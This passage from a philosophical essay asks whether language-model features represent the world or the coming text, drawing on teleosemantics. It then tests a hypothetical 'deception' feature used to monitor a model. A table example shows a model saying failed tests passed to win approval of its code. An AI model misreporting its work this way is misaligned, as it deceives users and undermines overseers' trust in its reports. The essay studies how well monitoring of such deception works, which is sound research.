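The principle chooses only among things that the mechanism has the function of responding to, so before applying it to a language model, we have to ask whether responding to rain is one of a feature's functions. If it is, the asymmetry seems to favour the weather, because rain causes some people to write about rain and their writing doesn't cause rain.

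In biology, a trait has the function of doing whatever evolution selected it for. Collier gives the standard example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Evolution selected hearts for pumping, because a silent heart would have been just as useful. The closest equivalent for a feature is whatever it did that lowered the loss during training:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

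Here p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and the sum runs over the training text. The loss depends only on the tokens and the model's weights.

Two worlds could have exactly the same training text even if every report of rain were true in one and false in the other. With the same random choices, training would produce the same weights in both. Toads, by contrast, would have starved if the same worm-shaped images had reached their eyes with no worms behind them. Evolution favoured toads that caught worms, and the images mattered only as a way to catch them. For a next-token predictor, responding to real rain is more like the heart's thumping, in that it often accompanies the useful effect without contributing to it.

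Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) supports the same conclusion. Shea defines a system's task functions as outcomes that it produces reliably and that a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised. A state's content comes from the correlation that explains, without relying on a further correlation, how the system performs those tasks. The toad's cells have distal content because their correlation with food explains feeding directly, whereas their correlation with retinal images helps to explain it only because those images correlate with food. In a next-token predictor, a feature's correlation with rain helps to explain successful prediction only because rain correlates with what people write. Its correlation with the coming text explains that success directly, so on this account its content concerns the text.

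Egan could reply that this brings the theorist's interests back in, since she regards explanatory relevance as partly pragmatic. If we described the task as answering questions about the weather, the correlation with rain would be the explanatory one. Shea's account limits how freely we can choose the description, because it requires that some process has stabilised the outcome. For GPT-2 XL, whose neurons Bills and colleagues labelled, the only such process was next-token training.

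Function therefore favours proximal content for models of this kind, and activation scores tend to favour it too. This agreement is little evidence that the scores track function, because they would favour proximal content anyway. Later training can change a feature's function. If a model is rewarded for writing code that passes its tests, success depends on what happens when the code runs, and a feature could acquire the function of tracking whether the code works. An activation score would still rank labels only by how well they predicted when the feature fired.

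### A feature labelled "deception"

Suppose a pipeline gives a feature the label "deception", with a perfect detection score on web text, and a company uses the feature to monitor its model. The label could mean "text about deceit" or "the model is deceiving". Williams and colleagues report that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief. By this definition, the two readings come apart in ordinary use:

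| What the model does | Text about deceit | The model is deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a novel about a con artist | yes | no |
| Plays a liar in a game that the user has set up | yes | no |
| Gets the date of a battle wrong | no | no |
| Says that failed tests passed, so that the user will approve its code | no | yes |

Suppose that in a million conversations, 10,000 are about deceit and the model deceives the user in 100. If the two are unrelated, about one conversation will be both. A feature that responds to text about deceit would then raise 10,000 alarms, about one of them correct, and miss about 99 of the 100 cases the company wants to catch. The company couldn't tell this from the feature's perfect detection score, because other people wrote the test passages and the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone in them.

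Web text could still rule out some labels, because it contains both scam emails that never mention deceit and honest articles about scams. A feature that fires on the emails but not on the articles responds to something like "the author is trying to deceive the reader". That would make it a more promising monitor, because the model is the author of its own answers. A separate test would have to check whether the feature works the same way when the model writes.

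What the company should do depends on what it thinks the label is. If labels only summarise when features fire, it has no grounds for using this one to detect deception by the model. A pragmatist would treat monitoring as a new purpose and check how well the feature identifies deception in the model's own conversations. Someone who thinks content depends on function would also ask what the feature contributes when the model misleads a user. On that view, switching the feature off should make the deception less frequent or less successful, not just make the model worse at discussing deceit.

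The stronger reading also assumes that the model has the right kind of mental states, or something close to them. Williams and colleagues note that deceiving requires intentions and lying requires beliefs, and that it is highly controversial whether current models have either. One could drop these requirements and count any output that predictably misleads users as deception, but such output can be found without looking inside the model, so someone who does look inside presumably wants more than that.

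Research on belief shows how such evidence can accumulate. According to Williams and colleagues, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers often picked up on things that accompanied truth in the training examples but not elsewhere. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the directions their own classifiers had found. Their interventions made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. A "deception" feature would need similar evidence. This would come from comparing conversations in which the model misleads a user about something it answers correctly in another setting with conversations in which it discusses deceit honestly.
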